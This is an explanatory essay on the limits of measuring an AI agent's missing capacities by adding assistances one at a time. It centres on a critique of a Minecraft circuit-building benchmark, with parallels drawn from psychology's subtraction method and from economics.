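# Splitting an AI agent's performance shortfall into parts by adding one assistance at a time, and the limits of the method

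## How adding help one piece at a time is meant to show what an agent lacks

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It calls a tool, receives the result and chooses its next action, until it finishes or runs out of budget. The software around the model, which researchers call the scaffold or sometimes the harness, supplies the prompts, the tools, some form of memory and the loop that runs the steps. To measure an agent, researchers run it on a set of tasks that a program can check. The share it completes is its success rate, and the share it fails to complete is its shortfall, so an agent that completes 20 tasks in 100 has a shortfall of 80 percentage points.

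A success rate doesn't show why an agent failed. An agent that builds a faulty circuit may have lacked a fact about the components, known the fact but placed a part backwards, or never run the test that would have exposed the fault. One way to find out is to give the agent a piece of help, such as a hint, a second agent to consult, a notebook with a fixed layout or even a perfect plan, and run the tasks again. Researchers treat the rise in the success rate as a measure of what was missing. *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to agents that build circuits in the video game Minecraft, and divided the whole gap between the unaided success rate and 100% among named capacities.

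An assistance is one such piece of help. An oracle is an assistance that gives the agent a correct answer to one part of the problem, such as the best next step.

### Removing a part and adding help

Machine-learning researchers have long run a similar experiment in reverse, called an ablation. They remove one component and rerun the evaluation with everything else held fixed, as Jarmak explains in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). In a typical example, *SAGE* (2026) disables one agent at a time in a system of the same name, whose three agents together write a program that detects fraud. Without the agent that refines the program, the detector's F1 score (a measure that combines missed frauds and false alarms) dropped by 36.19%. Replacing the agent that chooses the algorithm with a fixed template lowered the score by 25.74%.

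An ablation measures how much the parts of a finished system contribute, whereas adding an assistance gives an underperforming agent something it never had. This may be something nobody could supply in ordinary use, such as a perfect plan. A perfect plan has no value as a product, since anyone who can write one hardly needs the agent's planning, but it may show how much of the agent's failure comes from bad plans.

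### Notation and three designs

v(S) is the success rate when the agent has the set S of assistances. The baseline, v(none), is the rate with no assistance. Zhou and colleagues express the same quantity in different notation, as the probability that a model succeeds given a set of "contextual assistances".

The marginal gain of an assistance A is the change it makes when it joins a stated set: v(S with A) − v(S). The stated set matters, because A may have one gain when added to nothing and another when added to B. The residual is what remains of the shortfall with every assistance in place, 100% − v(all). For two assistances, the interaction is

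v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

The interaction between A and B can be rearranged as [v(AB) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(none)], which is the gain from A when B is present minus the gain from A when B is absent. If the interaction is zero, A adds the same gain with or without B. If it is positive, A and B together add more than the sum of their separate gains. If it is negative, they add less than that sum because their gains overlap.

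Suppose a team wants to study three assistances, A, B and C. Testing each one alone against the baseline takes four configurations: none, A, B and C. A cumulative design also takes four, but adds the assistances in a fixed order: none, A, AB and ABC. A factorial design tests every combination, which takes eight configurations for three assistances and 2ᵏ for k assistances.

The cumulative design has an appealing property. The baseline, the successive gains and the residual always add up to 100%, because every intermediate rate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For two assistances:

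v(none) + [v(A) − v(none)] + [v(AB) − v(A)] + [100% − v(AB)] = 100%.

This holds for any numbers, so the fact that the gains add up to the total is no evidence that they measure separate things. The psychologist Saul Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, identified the same error in brain imaging research. Two researchers had proposed using tasks of increasing complexity to test whether the effects of added mental processes sum. Their test could never fail, because it compared the sum of the steps in the series with the total.

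Only the factorial design measures all the interactions, and it requires many evaluations. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold components, and a sixth component would have doubled that number. Repeating just 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds on 100 questions took 16,000 evaluations. According to Liu, earlier work on agents did no more than remove one component at a time.

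Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating a gain. With 200 independent runs per configuration and success rates near 50%, chance alone gives each rate a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A marginal gain is the difference between two rates, so its standard error is about 5 points. An interaction combines four rates, so its standard error is about 7 points, and a real interaction of 10 points could easily be missed. Running the same tasks in every configuration and comparing the results task by task, as Jarmak advises, usually reduces these errors.

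Jarmak nonetheless thinks that a series of one-factor comparisons is usually enough to find the first unsupported attribution. That seems right for an engineer who wants to know whether a retrieval tool caused the improvement credited to it. Using the same numbers to divide a shortfall into shares is more ambitious, and two invented cases show that it can go badly wrong.

### Two invented cases

An office agent must fetch 100 figures from a company's archive, and it fetches 20 without help. Assistance A gives it a file's location, and assistance B gives it a password.

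In one archive, 80 of the 100 figures are in locked files with misleading names. The agent needs the location to find each file and the password to open it, so either assistance alone leaves the success rate at 20%, while both together raise it to 100%. A team that tested each assistance only on its own would measure no gain from either and would conclude that the 80-point shortfall had some other cause.

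In another archive, the 80 figures are in locked files that are easy to find, and an unlocked copy of each is in an obscure folder. Giving the agent either the password or the location of the copies is enough on its own to raise its success rate from 20% to 100%. The two separate gains add up to 160 points, twice the shortfall, and each seems to explain all of it.

A cumulative design works no better, because the order in which the team chose to add the assistance determines which capacity looks large. In the archive where the agent needs both pieces, the first adds nothing and the second adds 80 points. In the archive where either piece is enough, the first adds all 80 points and the second adds nothing.

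The table adds two mixed archives.

| What the 80 failed tasks need | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | +80 |
| Either A or B | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −80 |
| 40 need A only, 40 need B only | 20 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 40 need both, 40 need either | 20 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0 |

The two rows with zero interaction have identical success rates. In one, the method correctly shows what the agent lacks, since 40 tasks fail for lack of a location and 40 for lack of a password. In the other, no task fails for lack of one particular thing, and the dependence in half the tasks cancels the overlap in the other half. Telling these cases apart requires the results for individual tasks, because even a full factorial design gives the same averages for both. Averaging each gain over both orders, which gives the Shapley value, assigns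 40 points to each assistance in every row of the table.

Ablation, which starts with both assistances and removes one at a time, leads to the opposite errors. If the agent needs both, removing either lowers the score by 80 points, so the losses sum to 160. If either is enough, removing one doesn't lower the score, and both look useless. The large drops in *SAGE* are consistent with parts that depend on each other, as one would expect, since one agent refines the code another has written.

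### What has to hold for a gain to measure a capacity

Reading a gain as the size of a missing capacity takes three assumptions:

- The assistance supplies one thing only.
- It leaves the rest of the agent's behaviour as it was.
- Its effect does not depend on which other assistances are present.

Long before language models existed, psychologists needed to add one thing without changing anything else. In *The speed of mental processes* (1868), the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders wanted to time mental acts that no instrument could observe. He proposed to "interpose into the process of physiological time some new components of mental action" and see how much longer the whole process took (translation quoted by Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen in *Donders is dead*, 2015).

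Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988), in *Modern Mental Chronometry*, describe the three tasks Donders used. Task A had one possible signal and one response. Task B had several signals, each with its own response. Task C also had several signals, but the person responded to only one of them. Donders reasoned that task C required telling the signals apart, which task A did not, and that task B also required choosing a response. He therefore took the time for C minus the time for A as the duration of discrimination, and B minus C as the duration of choice. In the terms used above, this is a cumulative design with reaction time in place of the success rate, and its two differences sum to B minus A regardless of which mental processes the tasks involve.

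The method assumes that discrimination can be added to the sequence without changing the other steps, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. In Sternberg's formulation, the process that the two tasks share must be identical in both, at least in duration. This can fail when the harder task adds a choice of which key to press. Someone who already knows the key can ready the finger before the signal arrives, but someone who must first choose cannot, so adding the choice also changes the movement.

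Donders himself admitted that his procedure "was not irreproachable" and that repeated experiments gave very divergent results. Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory still took up the method with enthusiasm, and Wundt claimed to have isolated more than half a dozen kinds of mental process with it. In 1893 his student Oswald Külpe published a critique that Meyer and colleagues call devastating. Estimates for the same stage differed substantially between laboratories and shifted with the subjects' experience and frame of mind. Meyer and colleagues think this was probably because changing the task also changed the stages that the tasks had in common. The subtraction method fell out of favour for about half a century.

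Psychologists eventually found ways to test the assumption of pure insertion. One is a factorial design, which adds a fourth task so that two extra processes occur separately, together and not at all. Sternberg notes that if insertion is pure and durations add, one process should add the same amount of time whether or not the other is present, so the interaction formula should equal zero. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), a critique of brain-imaging studies, makes the broader point that pure insertion assumes the components of a task do not interact. It also reports a case where they do. Retrieving an object's name did not by itself activate a region in the lower temporal lobe, but it strongly changed that region's response when people recognised objects. A test of name retrieval alone would have found no effect there, just as giving an agent a file's location does not help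 if it lacks the password.

Donders worked with durations, which add up across successive stages, whereas the chances of getting through successive stages multiply. Suppose an agent finds the right file 40% of the time and, having found it, reads the figure correctly 50% of the time, so that it succeeds in 20% of tasks. A perfect finder raises this to 50%, a perfect reader raises it to 40%, and both together raise it to 100%. The separate gains are 30 and 20 points of the 80-point shortfall, and the remaining 30 points are the interaction. Finding is therefore worth 30 points if the team fixes it first and 60 if it fixes reading first. The gains depend on order even though insertion is pure, meaning that neither assistance changes the other stage. This problem is separate from floor and ceiling effects, which occur because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Sternberg requires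 anyone who splits up a composite measure to know, or to test, the rule by which the parts combine, and there is no general reason to expect that rule to be addition for an agent's success rate.

The other assumptions are harder to meet with agents too. Jarmak points out that deleting a written skill from an agent's prompt also shortens the prompt, so a change in performance could come from the lost guidance, the shorter context, or both. Agents can also ignore the help they receive. In one of Jarmak's candidate tasks, the agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test, so the result couldn't be used to judge the tool's worth.

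Zhou and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems in their Minecraft study. A hint about what to investigate may also signal that investigating is worthwhile, so the gain may reflect both the hint's information and the model's response to being prompted. The research sub-agent may help partly because it gets the main agent to experiment at all. It also needs some way to pass its findings back to the main agent, so nobody can measure its contribution entirely on its own.

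## The Minecraft study that added hints, a research sub-agent and a structured notebook

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent can find out how something works and then use the finding to build a device, a cycle they call the discovery-to-application loop. Their benchmark, SciCrafter, is set in Minecraft, where players build with cubic blocks, some of which behave like electrical parts. The agent has to wire these parts up so that one press of a button lights a set of lamps in a given pattern. The best unaided agents managed this in about a quarter of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues then added help in stages to see what the agents lacked.

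### The circuits and why large ones need new knowledge

Wiring in Minecraft uses a powder called redstone dust. A button sends power into the block it sits on, a trail of dust carries the power away, and a lamp lights when it touches powered dust. In each task the agent gets a flat, empty area extending 10 blocks in every direction from a central point. It can build only with buttons, lamps, dust, torches, repeaters, stone and glass, but it can use as many of each as it wants. When the agent submits its circuit, a program presses the button and records the state of every lamp at each tick, which is a twentieth of a second. The lamps' timing is allowed to be off by one tick.

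The tasks come in five families:

- *Simultaneous*: all the lamps light together.
- *Branch reach*: all the lamps light together, and the wiring has to include a trunk with at least one T-shaped branch.
- *Sequential*: the lamps light one after another, with a given delay between them.
- *Equal delay*: lamps at distances of 4, 8, 12 and 16 blocks light together.
- *Pulse*: all the lamps light at once, stay on for a given time and go out.

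Each family has five levels, with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 lamps, which makes 25 tasks.

Circuit designs that work for 4 lamps stop working at higher levels, which have more lamps. Dust connects only to its neighbours to the north, south, east and west, so lamps that lie diagonally from the button need branching wires. The signal starts at strength 15 and loses 1 with every block of dust, so it runs out after 15 blocks. A repeater restores the signal to full strength, but it passes power in only one direction and adds a delay of at least a tenth of a second, or two ticks, which is twice the tolerance. A lamp behind a repeater therefore lights too late to match a lamp without one, so the agent has to put repeaters on the short wires as well to slow them down. An agent that accounts for the fading signal but not the delay can build a circuit that lights every lamp but still fails the test.

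Zhou and colleagues designed the levels so that agents would have to discover these rules instead of reciting them. It is uncertain how far they succeeded, because Minecraft players have documented redstone online for years and language models learn from such text. An agent may therefore solve a level by experimenting or by recalling what the model already knew. Zhou and colleagues plan to randomise the game's rules in a later version so that agents can't solve levels from memory.

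### How the agents worked

All eight models ran in the same scaffold, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were among the strongest models available in late 2025. The others were xAI's Grok 4, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and three of Alibaba's Qwen models.

An agent could place blocks, read their states, scan the circuit and press the button. It had 50 verification trials per task, each of which consisted of pressing the button and observing what happened. The game returned only the changes in the blocks, so the agent had to judge for itself whether the circuit would pass.

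Each model attempted the 25 tasks eight times in every configuration, so each success rate is based on 200 attempts. One attempt changes the rate by half a percentage point.

In the main results, the agents followed a curriculum. They started each family with 4 lamps, worked up to 64 and kept what they had learned. Gemini 3 Pro's baseline was 26.0% with this curriculum and 15.5% when it faced every task afresh. The baseline in the main results therefore excludes the studied assistances but includes the help of what the agents learned from easier circuits.

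### Three kinds of help

The simplest assistance is a hint of a few words. Zhou and colleagues call it an oracle hint, because they already know which piece of knowledge each level requires. It should direct the agent to the right area without giving away the mechanism. These are the hints for the simultaneous family:

| Lamps | What the agent has to find out | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | How a button powers the block it sits on, and where dust connects | Strong-Power-Support-Block |
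| 8 | How to reach diagonal lamps through secondary hubs | Nested-Hub-Fanout |
| 16 | How the signal weakens with distance | Signal-Strength-Decay |
| 32 | How to feed many lamps in a crowded space without dead or accidental connections | Attenuation-Aware-Fanout |
| 64 | Where to put repeaters, given their direction and delay | Repeater-Signal-Regeneration |

Some of these hints reveal more than a topic. An agent that reads "Signal-Strength-Decay" no longer has to discover that signals decay, though it still has to find the rate. "Nested-Hub-Fanout" nearly describes the layout of a working circuit. A gain from such hints probably reflects some help with discovery and design, as well as help with asking the right question.

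The second assistance is a sub-agent that Zhou and colleagues call the scientist. When the main agent meets something it doesn't know, it sends the sub-agent a question, such as how long a stone button stays pressed. The sub-agent then works through an experiment template with eight parts:

1. the research question;
2. a hypothesis;
3. the design, with the variables and a control group;
4. the steps;
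5. a record of each trial;
6. the results;
7. an analysis;
8. the next steps.

A checklist at the end reminds it to change one variable at a time and to repeat each test at least three times.

The scientist contributes a procedure but no facts about the game. Its button presses count towards the 50 trials, so its measured benefit already accounts for the main agent having fewer trials of its own. But the budget doesn't limit how much text a model generates, so an agent with a scientist can do more reasoning per press.

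Adding the scientist also adds instructions for the main agent. The prompt published by Zhou and colleagues forbids it from guessing about the laws of the game and requires it to delegate whenever it is uncertain. Those instructions alone might improve the agent's performance, even if the sub-agent's template were useless.

The third assistance concerns the knowledge book, the notebook in which the scientist records its findings for the main agent. In the format that worked best, every entry has a claim, a proof, constraints and an example. In a sample entry on fading signals, the claim is that signal strength falls by exactly 1 per block, up to a range of 15 blocks. The proof is a reading of 14 next to a source of strength 15 and a reading of zero at the sixteenth block. The constraints limit the claim to redstone dust. The example is to place a repeater just before a wire splits, so that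 every branch starts at full strength.

### How the study defines the four gaps

Zhou and colleagues divide the loop into four capacities: identifying what one needs to know, discovering it by experiment, consolidating it in a reusable form, and applying it. They assign each capacity a gap. Let H stand for the hint, R for the research sub-agent, N for the notebook in the claim format and F for a notebook with free-form summaries. In the notation introduced earlier, the definitions are:

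- Identification gap = v(H) − v(none)
- Discovery gap = v(HRN) − v(H)
- Consolidation gap = v(HRN) − v(HRF)
- Application gap = 100% − v(HRN)

The study adds assistance cumulatively, always starting with the hint. Zhou and colleagues state that the baseline and the four gaps add up to 100%, but the discovery gap already includes the consolidation gap, so this sum counts consolidation twice. Only the baseline and the three gaps other than consolidation can add up to 100%.

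The discovery gap includes the notebook because the sub-agent has to pass on its findings. Zhou and colleagues defend this by arguing that a notebook format organises information but doesn't create any, so the best format shows the true value of the sub-agent's discoveries. But the scientist updates the notebook after every round of experiments, rather than writing it once at the end, and starts the next round with the updated version. In the claim format, the scientist is also prompted to identify which assumptions need further validation. A better format may therefore lead to better experiments as well as better notes.

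The application gap is the shortfall that remains after all the assistances are added, so unlike the other gaps, it has no assistance that measures it. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to spatial reasoning, code generation and the handling of long tasks, none of which they assisted. But it also includes every failure that the assistances were supposed to prevent and didn't. For example, if the scientist runs its experiments but misses the delay of a repeater, the resulting failure counts towards the application gap. Another configuration that gave the agent a complete and correct list of the relevant rules would have distinguished agents that don't know the rules from agents that can't build with them.

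### What the assistances added

The table gives success rates in the curriculum and the three gaps that follow from them.

| Model | Baseline | With hint | With hint and scientist | Identification gap | Discovery gap | Application gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0 | 52.5 | 64.0 | 26.5 | 11.5 | 36.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 25.5 | 9.0 | 40.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.0 | 45.5 | 53.0 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 47.0 |
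| Grok 4 | 22.5 | 42.5 | 56.5 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 | 25.0 | 13.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5 | 42.5 | 55.5 | 24.0 | 13.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 43.0 | 15.0 | 14.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5 | 37.5 | 46.5 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 53.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro completed 52 of its 200 attempts unaided, 105 with hints, and 128 with hints and the scientist. Hints of a few words roughly doubled most models' success rates and more than tripled Qwen3-32B's. Adding the scientist and its notebook raised success rates by another 7.5 to 14 percentage points. No model lit 64 lamps correctly, even with all this help.

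These are large effects for such small changes, and someone who wants agents to build better circuits can use them as reported. It is harder to treat them as measures of how much of a capacity each model lacks, because the two weakest models rank differently with and without the curriculum. With it, hints added 27.0 points for Qwen3-32B but only 15.0 for Qwen2.5-72B, which would mean that Qwen3-32B was much worse at identifying what it needed to know. Without it, hints added 19.5 points for Qwen3-32B and 25.5 for Qwen2.5-72B. The models were the same in both settings, so at least one of the rankings reflects something other than a fixed capacity. The difference could be chance. It could also be that a hint helps only an agent that knows enough to use it, and that the curriculum changed what each model knew when it received the hint.

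Zhou and colleagues also publish Gemini 3 Pro's results for every single task. Averaging them by family shows how much variety the overall figures hide:

| Family | Baseline | With hint | With hint and scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 37.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| Branch reach | 32.5 | 42.5 | 62.5 |
| Sequential | 12.5 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Equal delay | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Pulse | 27.5 | 52.5 | 72.5 |

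The identification gap of 26.5 points is an average of gains that range from 10 points for branch reach to 42.5 for equal delay. The scientist added almost nothing after the hint for equal delay, but for branch reach it added twice as much as the hint had. Each rate in this table comes from only 40 attempts, so much of the spread may be due to chance.

The sequential circuits have the lowest baseline, but with hints Gemini 3 Pro went from 5 successes in 40 attempts to 20, and did better on them than on branch reach. Zhou and colleagues call these circuits "consistently the most difficult" and suggest that they demand precise reasoning about space and time, a known weakness of language models. But a keyword can't teach an agent to reason precisely about time, so much of the difficulty must have come from something a keyword could fix.

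Zhou and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro with hints and the scientist, once with each of three notebook formats. The success rate was 58.0% with free-form summaries, 60.5% with a format that recorded a finding, an explanation and an example, and 64.0% with one that recorded a claim, proof, constraints and an example. Hints alone had given 52.5%, so adding the scientist raised the rate by 5.5 points with free-form summaries and 11.5 points with the best format. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models are poor at deciding how to store what they learn. They think the claim format probably did best because it records the conditions under which a claim holds.

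The evidence for that explanation is thin. The prompt for the finding format also calls for constraints, edge cases and failure modes, under the heading of explanation, so both structured formats call for the conditions. The prompt for free-form notes is one sentence, while the other two are many lines long and call for details and examples, so the comparison changes how much the model writes as well as how it arranges the material. The margin between the two structured formats is also only 3.5 points, or seven attempts out of 200, for one model.

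### What Zhou and colleagues conclude

The study's main conclusion is that application remains the largest gap for every model. It adds that identifying what to ask is becoming a major hurdle for the strongest models, and describes this as a shift from "solving problems right" to "raising the right problems".

The first part follows from the definitions and the table, though the application gap includes whatever the assistances failed to fix. The table supports the second part less clearly. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from hints than four of the other five models, but their lead over Qwen3-235B is at most 2.5 points, and Qwen3-32B, which has the lowest baseline, has the largest identification gap. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 stand out more for their small application gaps, 36.0 and 40.0 points compared with more than 50 for the two weakest models. Identification makes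 up a larger share of their shortfall than of Qwen3-32B's only because the rest of their shortfall is smaller.

The abstract of an earlier version of *Can Current Language Models Close the Discovery to Application Loop?* went further, naming identification as the primary limitation for frontier models. The study's project page, *SciCrafter*, still has a diagram that appears to show the numbers behind that claim. In the diagram, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate rises from 25% to 58% with hints and to 69% with the scientist, which makes the identification gap 33 points and the application gap 31. In the newer table on the same page, the application gap is larger by 9.5 points.

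The project page doesn't explain the difference. A shift of about five points in each of two success rates changed the answer to the study's central question for its best model. The consolidation gap also shrank from 9 points to 6 between the two sets of numbers.

Zhou and colleagues also offer a more direct kind of evidence, a catalogue of 12 faulty circuits for the 32-lamp simultaneous task. They link each type of fault to one of the gaps:

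- *Structural faults* belong to application. In one circuit four repeaters face backwards, and only 8 of the 32 lamps light.
- *Signal faults* belong to discovery. In another, 94 pieces of dust wind across the area without a repeater, and the signal dies after the first 10 lamps.
- *Wire-direction faults* belong to identification. Dust delivers power only in the directions in which it visibly connects, so lamps beside a fully powered wire can stay dark.

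According to *SciCrafter*, long wires without a repeater are common in the smaller Qwen models, backward repeaters are typical of middling models such as Grok 4, and even the strongest models make wire-direction faults. This would fit the idea that the bottleneck moves as models improve.

However, the faults do not match what the assistances supply. The hint for 32 lamps is "Attenuation-Aware-Fanout", and Zhou and colleagues classify attenuation, the fading of the signal, under discovery. They classify wire direction under identification, but none of the five hints for this family mentions it. If an agent read its hint and stopped building wires too long to carry the signal, the gain would count towards the identification gap, even though the original fault would be classified as a failure of discovery.

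Some of the sorting is debatable as well. A circuit that lacks the four pieces of dust next to its centre counts as a failure of application, while one with two sections not connected to the button counts as a failure of identification, even though both lack a connection to the power source. The catalogue is useful as a description of how circuits go wrong, but it can't confirm the sizes of the gaps.

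### Their own caveats and the age of the results

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge most of the method's weaknesses. They write that the effects of their assistances are "not fully orthogonal", meaning that the assistances do not act on separate capacities. They note that hints and the scientist may simply encourage an agent to explore, and that application underlies every other stage, since an agent also has to reason and plan when it chooses a question or runs an experiment. They advise readers to treat the gaps as the marginal utility of each form of help, not as clean measurements of isolated capacities. Read that way, the table is a sound record of what the hint added to a bare agent and what the scientist added to an agent that already had the hint. To support the claim that the bottleneck shifts from one capacity to another, one would also need to know at least what the scientist adds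 without the hint. Zhou and colleagues ran that condition and report it in an appendix.

They also note that the results describe a model used with Claude Code, and that a scaffold with better memory and experiment tracking might do better. Minecraft is an easy setting for experiments because its rules never vary and its measurements contain no noise, so an agent that repeats an experiment will normally get the same result.

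The results are also about a year behind the current models, and the project page lists no results for newer models. Agents have since become much better at Minecraft in general. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents from Google DeepMind that started with nothing in a random world and defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The agents wrote 2,783 programs along the way. This result can't be converted into a SciCrafter score, because the task was different from wiring lamps and had no limit of 50 trials.

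The setup suggests that a modern agent's baseline may already include some of the help that Zhou and colleagues added. In every environment, the Gemini agents had the same instructions to check the result of each action, try out new tools on short tasks and record the mechanics they discovered in a shared memory. These instructions overlap with the scientist's template and the notebook. Faldor and colleagues did not run the team without them, so how much the instructions contributed is unknown.

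The agents had no instructions about what to investigate, and in one episode this seems to have delayed them by hours. They opened the portal to the dragon a little over 13 hours into the run and fought it repeatedly without success. At about hour 21, one agent finally pointed out that crystals on top of nearby pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. The team then spent almost five hours destroying the crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes after they destroyed the last one.

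## The Minecraft results with the assistances added in another order

In an appendix, Zhou and colleagues report how the agents did with the scientist, a research sub-agent, but no hint. These results complete a factorial design for the two assistances, so anyone can recompute the gaps with the scientist added first. The gains, interactions, Shapley values and standard errors here are calculated from the published success rates.

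### The same attempts in two orders

In the curriculum, the scientist alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate from 26.0% to 35.0%, a gain of 9.0 points, and the hint then added 29.0 points. With the order reversed, the hint added 26.5 points and the scientist then added 11.5. The total gain was 38 points in both orders, and most of it came from the hint.

The order matters more for two other models when they face every task afresh instead of working up through the levels:

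| Model and setting | Neither | Hint | Scientist | Both | Hint's gain if added first / second | Scientist's gain if added first / second | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, curriculum | 26.0 | 52.5 | 35.0 | 64.0 | 26.5 / 29.0 | 9.0 / 11.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2, separate tasks | 22.0 | 40.5 | 33.5 | 63.0 | 18.5 / 29.5 | 11.5 / 22.5 | +11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, separate tasks | 11.5 | 37.0 | 25.0 | 39.5 | 25.5 / 14.5 | 13.5 / 2.5 | −11.0 |

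With the hint added first, GPT-5.2 has an identification gap of 18.5 points and a discovery gap of 22.5, which suggests the agent is worse at running experiments than at knowing what to investigate. The same attempts by the same agent give gaps of 29.5 and 11.5 when the scientist is added first, which suggests the reverse.

Qwen2.5-72B's discovery gap is 2.5 points in one order and 13.5 in the other. The order also changes which model has the larger gap. With the hint first, GPT-5.2's gap is nine times Qwen2.5-72B's, but with the scientist first it is slightly smaller.

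The study's main results use the curriculum, where the interactions are smaller, between −3 and +6 points. Even with the curriculum, which of Qwen2.5-72B's gaps is larger depends on the order. If the hint is added first, it adds 15.0 points and the scientist adds 14.0. If the scientist is added first, the hint adds 13.0 and the scientist adds 16.0. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and setting, the hint adds more than the scientist in either order, so the claim that identification is a larger gap than discovery mostly holds.

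The sizes of the gaps are less stable. The project page, *SciCrafter*, describes the identification gap of frontier models as "nearly three times larger" than the discovery gap. In the curriculum, the ratio of the identification gap to the discovery gap for GPT-5.2 is 2.8 when the hint is added first and 3.9 when the scientist is added first. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratios are 1.9 and 1.5, respectively.

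### Help that overlaps and help that depends on other help

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's tasks, attempted without the curriculum, show how a negative and a positive interaction can arise. In the simpler task, the agent had to light 4 lamps simultaneously. It succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts unaided, 8 with the hint, 7 with the scientist and 6 with both. Either kind of help was enough, so adding the second brought no further improvement. The same was true of the office agent, which could reach its figures with either a password or the location of an unlocked copy.

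The other task is to light 32 lamps in sequence. The agent never managed it unaided or with the hint alone, succeeded once in 8 attempts with the scientist alone, and succeeded 5 times with both. The agent seems to have needed both kinds of help, like the office agent that had to find a file and unlock it.

Because these two tasks have the most extreme interactions of the 25, and each configuration had only 8 attempts, luck probably made the patterns look cleaner than they are. But both patterns are plausible. With a small circuit, an agent may fail because it lacks one fact, which either a hint or an experiment can help it find. With a large circuit, it may need both to know what to investigate and to measure it properly.

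These interactions have several possible explanations, which the average success rates alone can't distinguish. GPT-5.2's positive interaction could mean that a scientist is of limited use without a good question, especially since its experiments use up the agent's 50 trials. Qwen2.5-72B's negative interaction could mean that the hint and the scientist both help mainly by getting the agent to experiment, as Zhou and colleagues suspect. It could also mean that, after either kind of help, the model's weakness at building circuits becomes the obstacle.

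Zhou and colleagues conclude that hints "can amplify the effectiveness of the scientist sub-agent", because the scientist added 9.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro without the hint and 11.5 with it. But the difference is only 2.5 points, or 5 attempts out of 200. When the same model faced each task afresh, the scientist added 5.5 fewer points with the hint than without it. In the curriculum, the scientist also added less with the hint for four of the eight models.

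### The same problem in economics

Economists have long added explanatory variables to a regression one at a time. A researcher explaining a wage gap between two groups might add schooling, which shrinks the gap, then test scores, which shrink it again, and credit each variable with the reduction that followed. Gelbach (2016), in *When Do Covariates Matter?*, calls this "problematic, due to sequence sensitivity" when the added variables are correlated. People with more schooling tend to have higher test scores, so whichever variable is added first is credited with the part of the gap that either could explain.

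Gelbach avoids the dependence on order by fitting the full model once, with every variable in it, and calculating from that model how much each variable moved the original estimate. In the wage example, schooling's contribution is its effect on wages in the full model multiplied by the difference in schooling between the groups.

The remedy doesn't apply to SciCrafter, because order matters there for a different reason. Schooling and test scores are correlated in the population, so their order would matter even if their effects on wages added up. Zhou and colleagues decided which agents got which help, so the hint and the scientist can't be correlated in that way. Their order matters only if the effect of one depends on whether the agent also has the other, and then the hint has no single effect to calculate.

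Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) address this kind of case in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, written for economists who build a model of something such as household wealth and then switch off its inputs one by one to see how much each matters. When the inputs combine in a non-linear way, each input's measured contribution depends on the order of removal, and the contributions need not add up to the total. They praise a study of retirement savings that reported one order in its main text and then checked others. Zhou and colleagues already have the data to do the same, and it would take only one extra column.

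### The application gap comes last in every order

Swapping the hint and the scientist leaves the application gap unchanged, at 36.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro in the curriculum, but only because the study has no assistance for application, so that gap always comes last. The unchanged gap is therefore not evidence that the study's main conclusion, that application is the largest gap, holds regardless of order.

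An assistance can add more points when it is added last. Suppose the chances of getting through each stage multiply, as they did for the agent that had to find a file and then read it. The hint multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's success rate by 2.02, and the scientist then multiplied it by 1.22. Perfect application would have to multiply it by 1.56 to raise it from 64% to 100%. If application could be fixed first, the success rate would rise from 26.0% to 40.6%, a gain of 14.6 points instead of 36. The hint would then add 41.4 points and the scientist 18.0, making identification by far the largest gap.

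If the chances multiply, the separate results for the hint and the scientist predict a success rate of 70.7% with both. Gemini 3 Pro reached 64.0%, but the prediction has a standard error of about 12 points, so the data are compatible with both multiplication and simple addition.

### Why the four gaps add up to 106%

Because the discovery gap already includes the consolidation gap, the baseline and the four gaps don't sum to 100%. For Gemini 3 Pro in the curriculum they come to

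26.0 + 26.5 + 11.5 + 6.0 + 36.0 = 106.0.

The extra 6 points are the consolidation gap. The older figures on the *SciCrafter* page have the same fault and add up to 109 (25 + 33 + 11 + 9 + 31).

A split that does add up treats the notebook format as a separate step after the scientist:

| Step | Success rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.0 | |
| Add the hint | 52.5 | 26.5 |
| Add the scientist with free-form notes | 58.0 | 5.5 |
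| Switch to the claim format | 64.0 | 6.0 |
| Remaining shortfall | | 36.0 |

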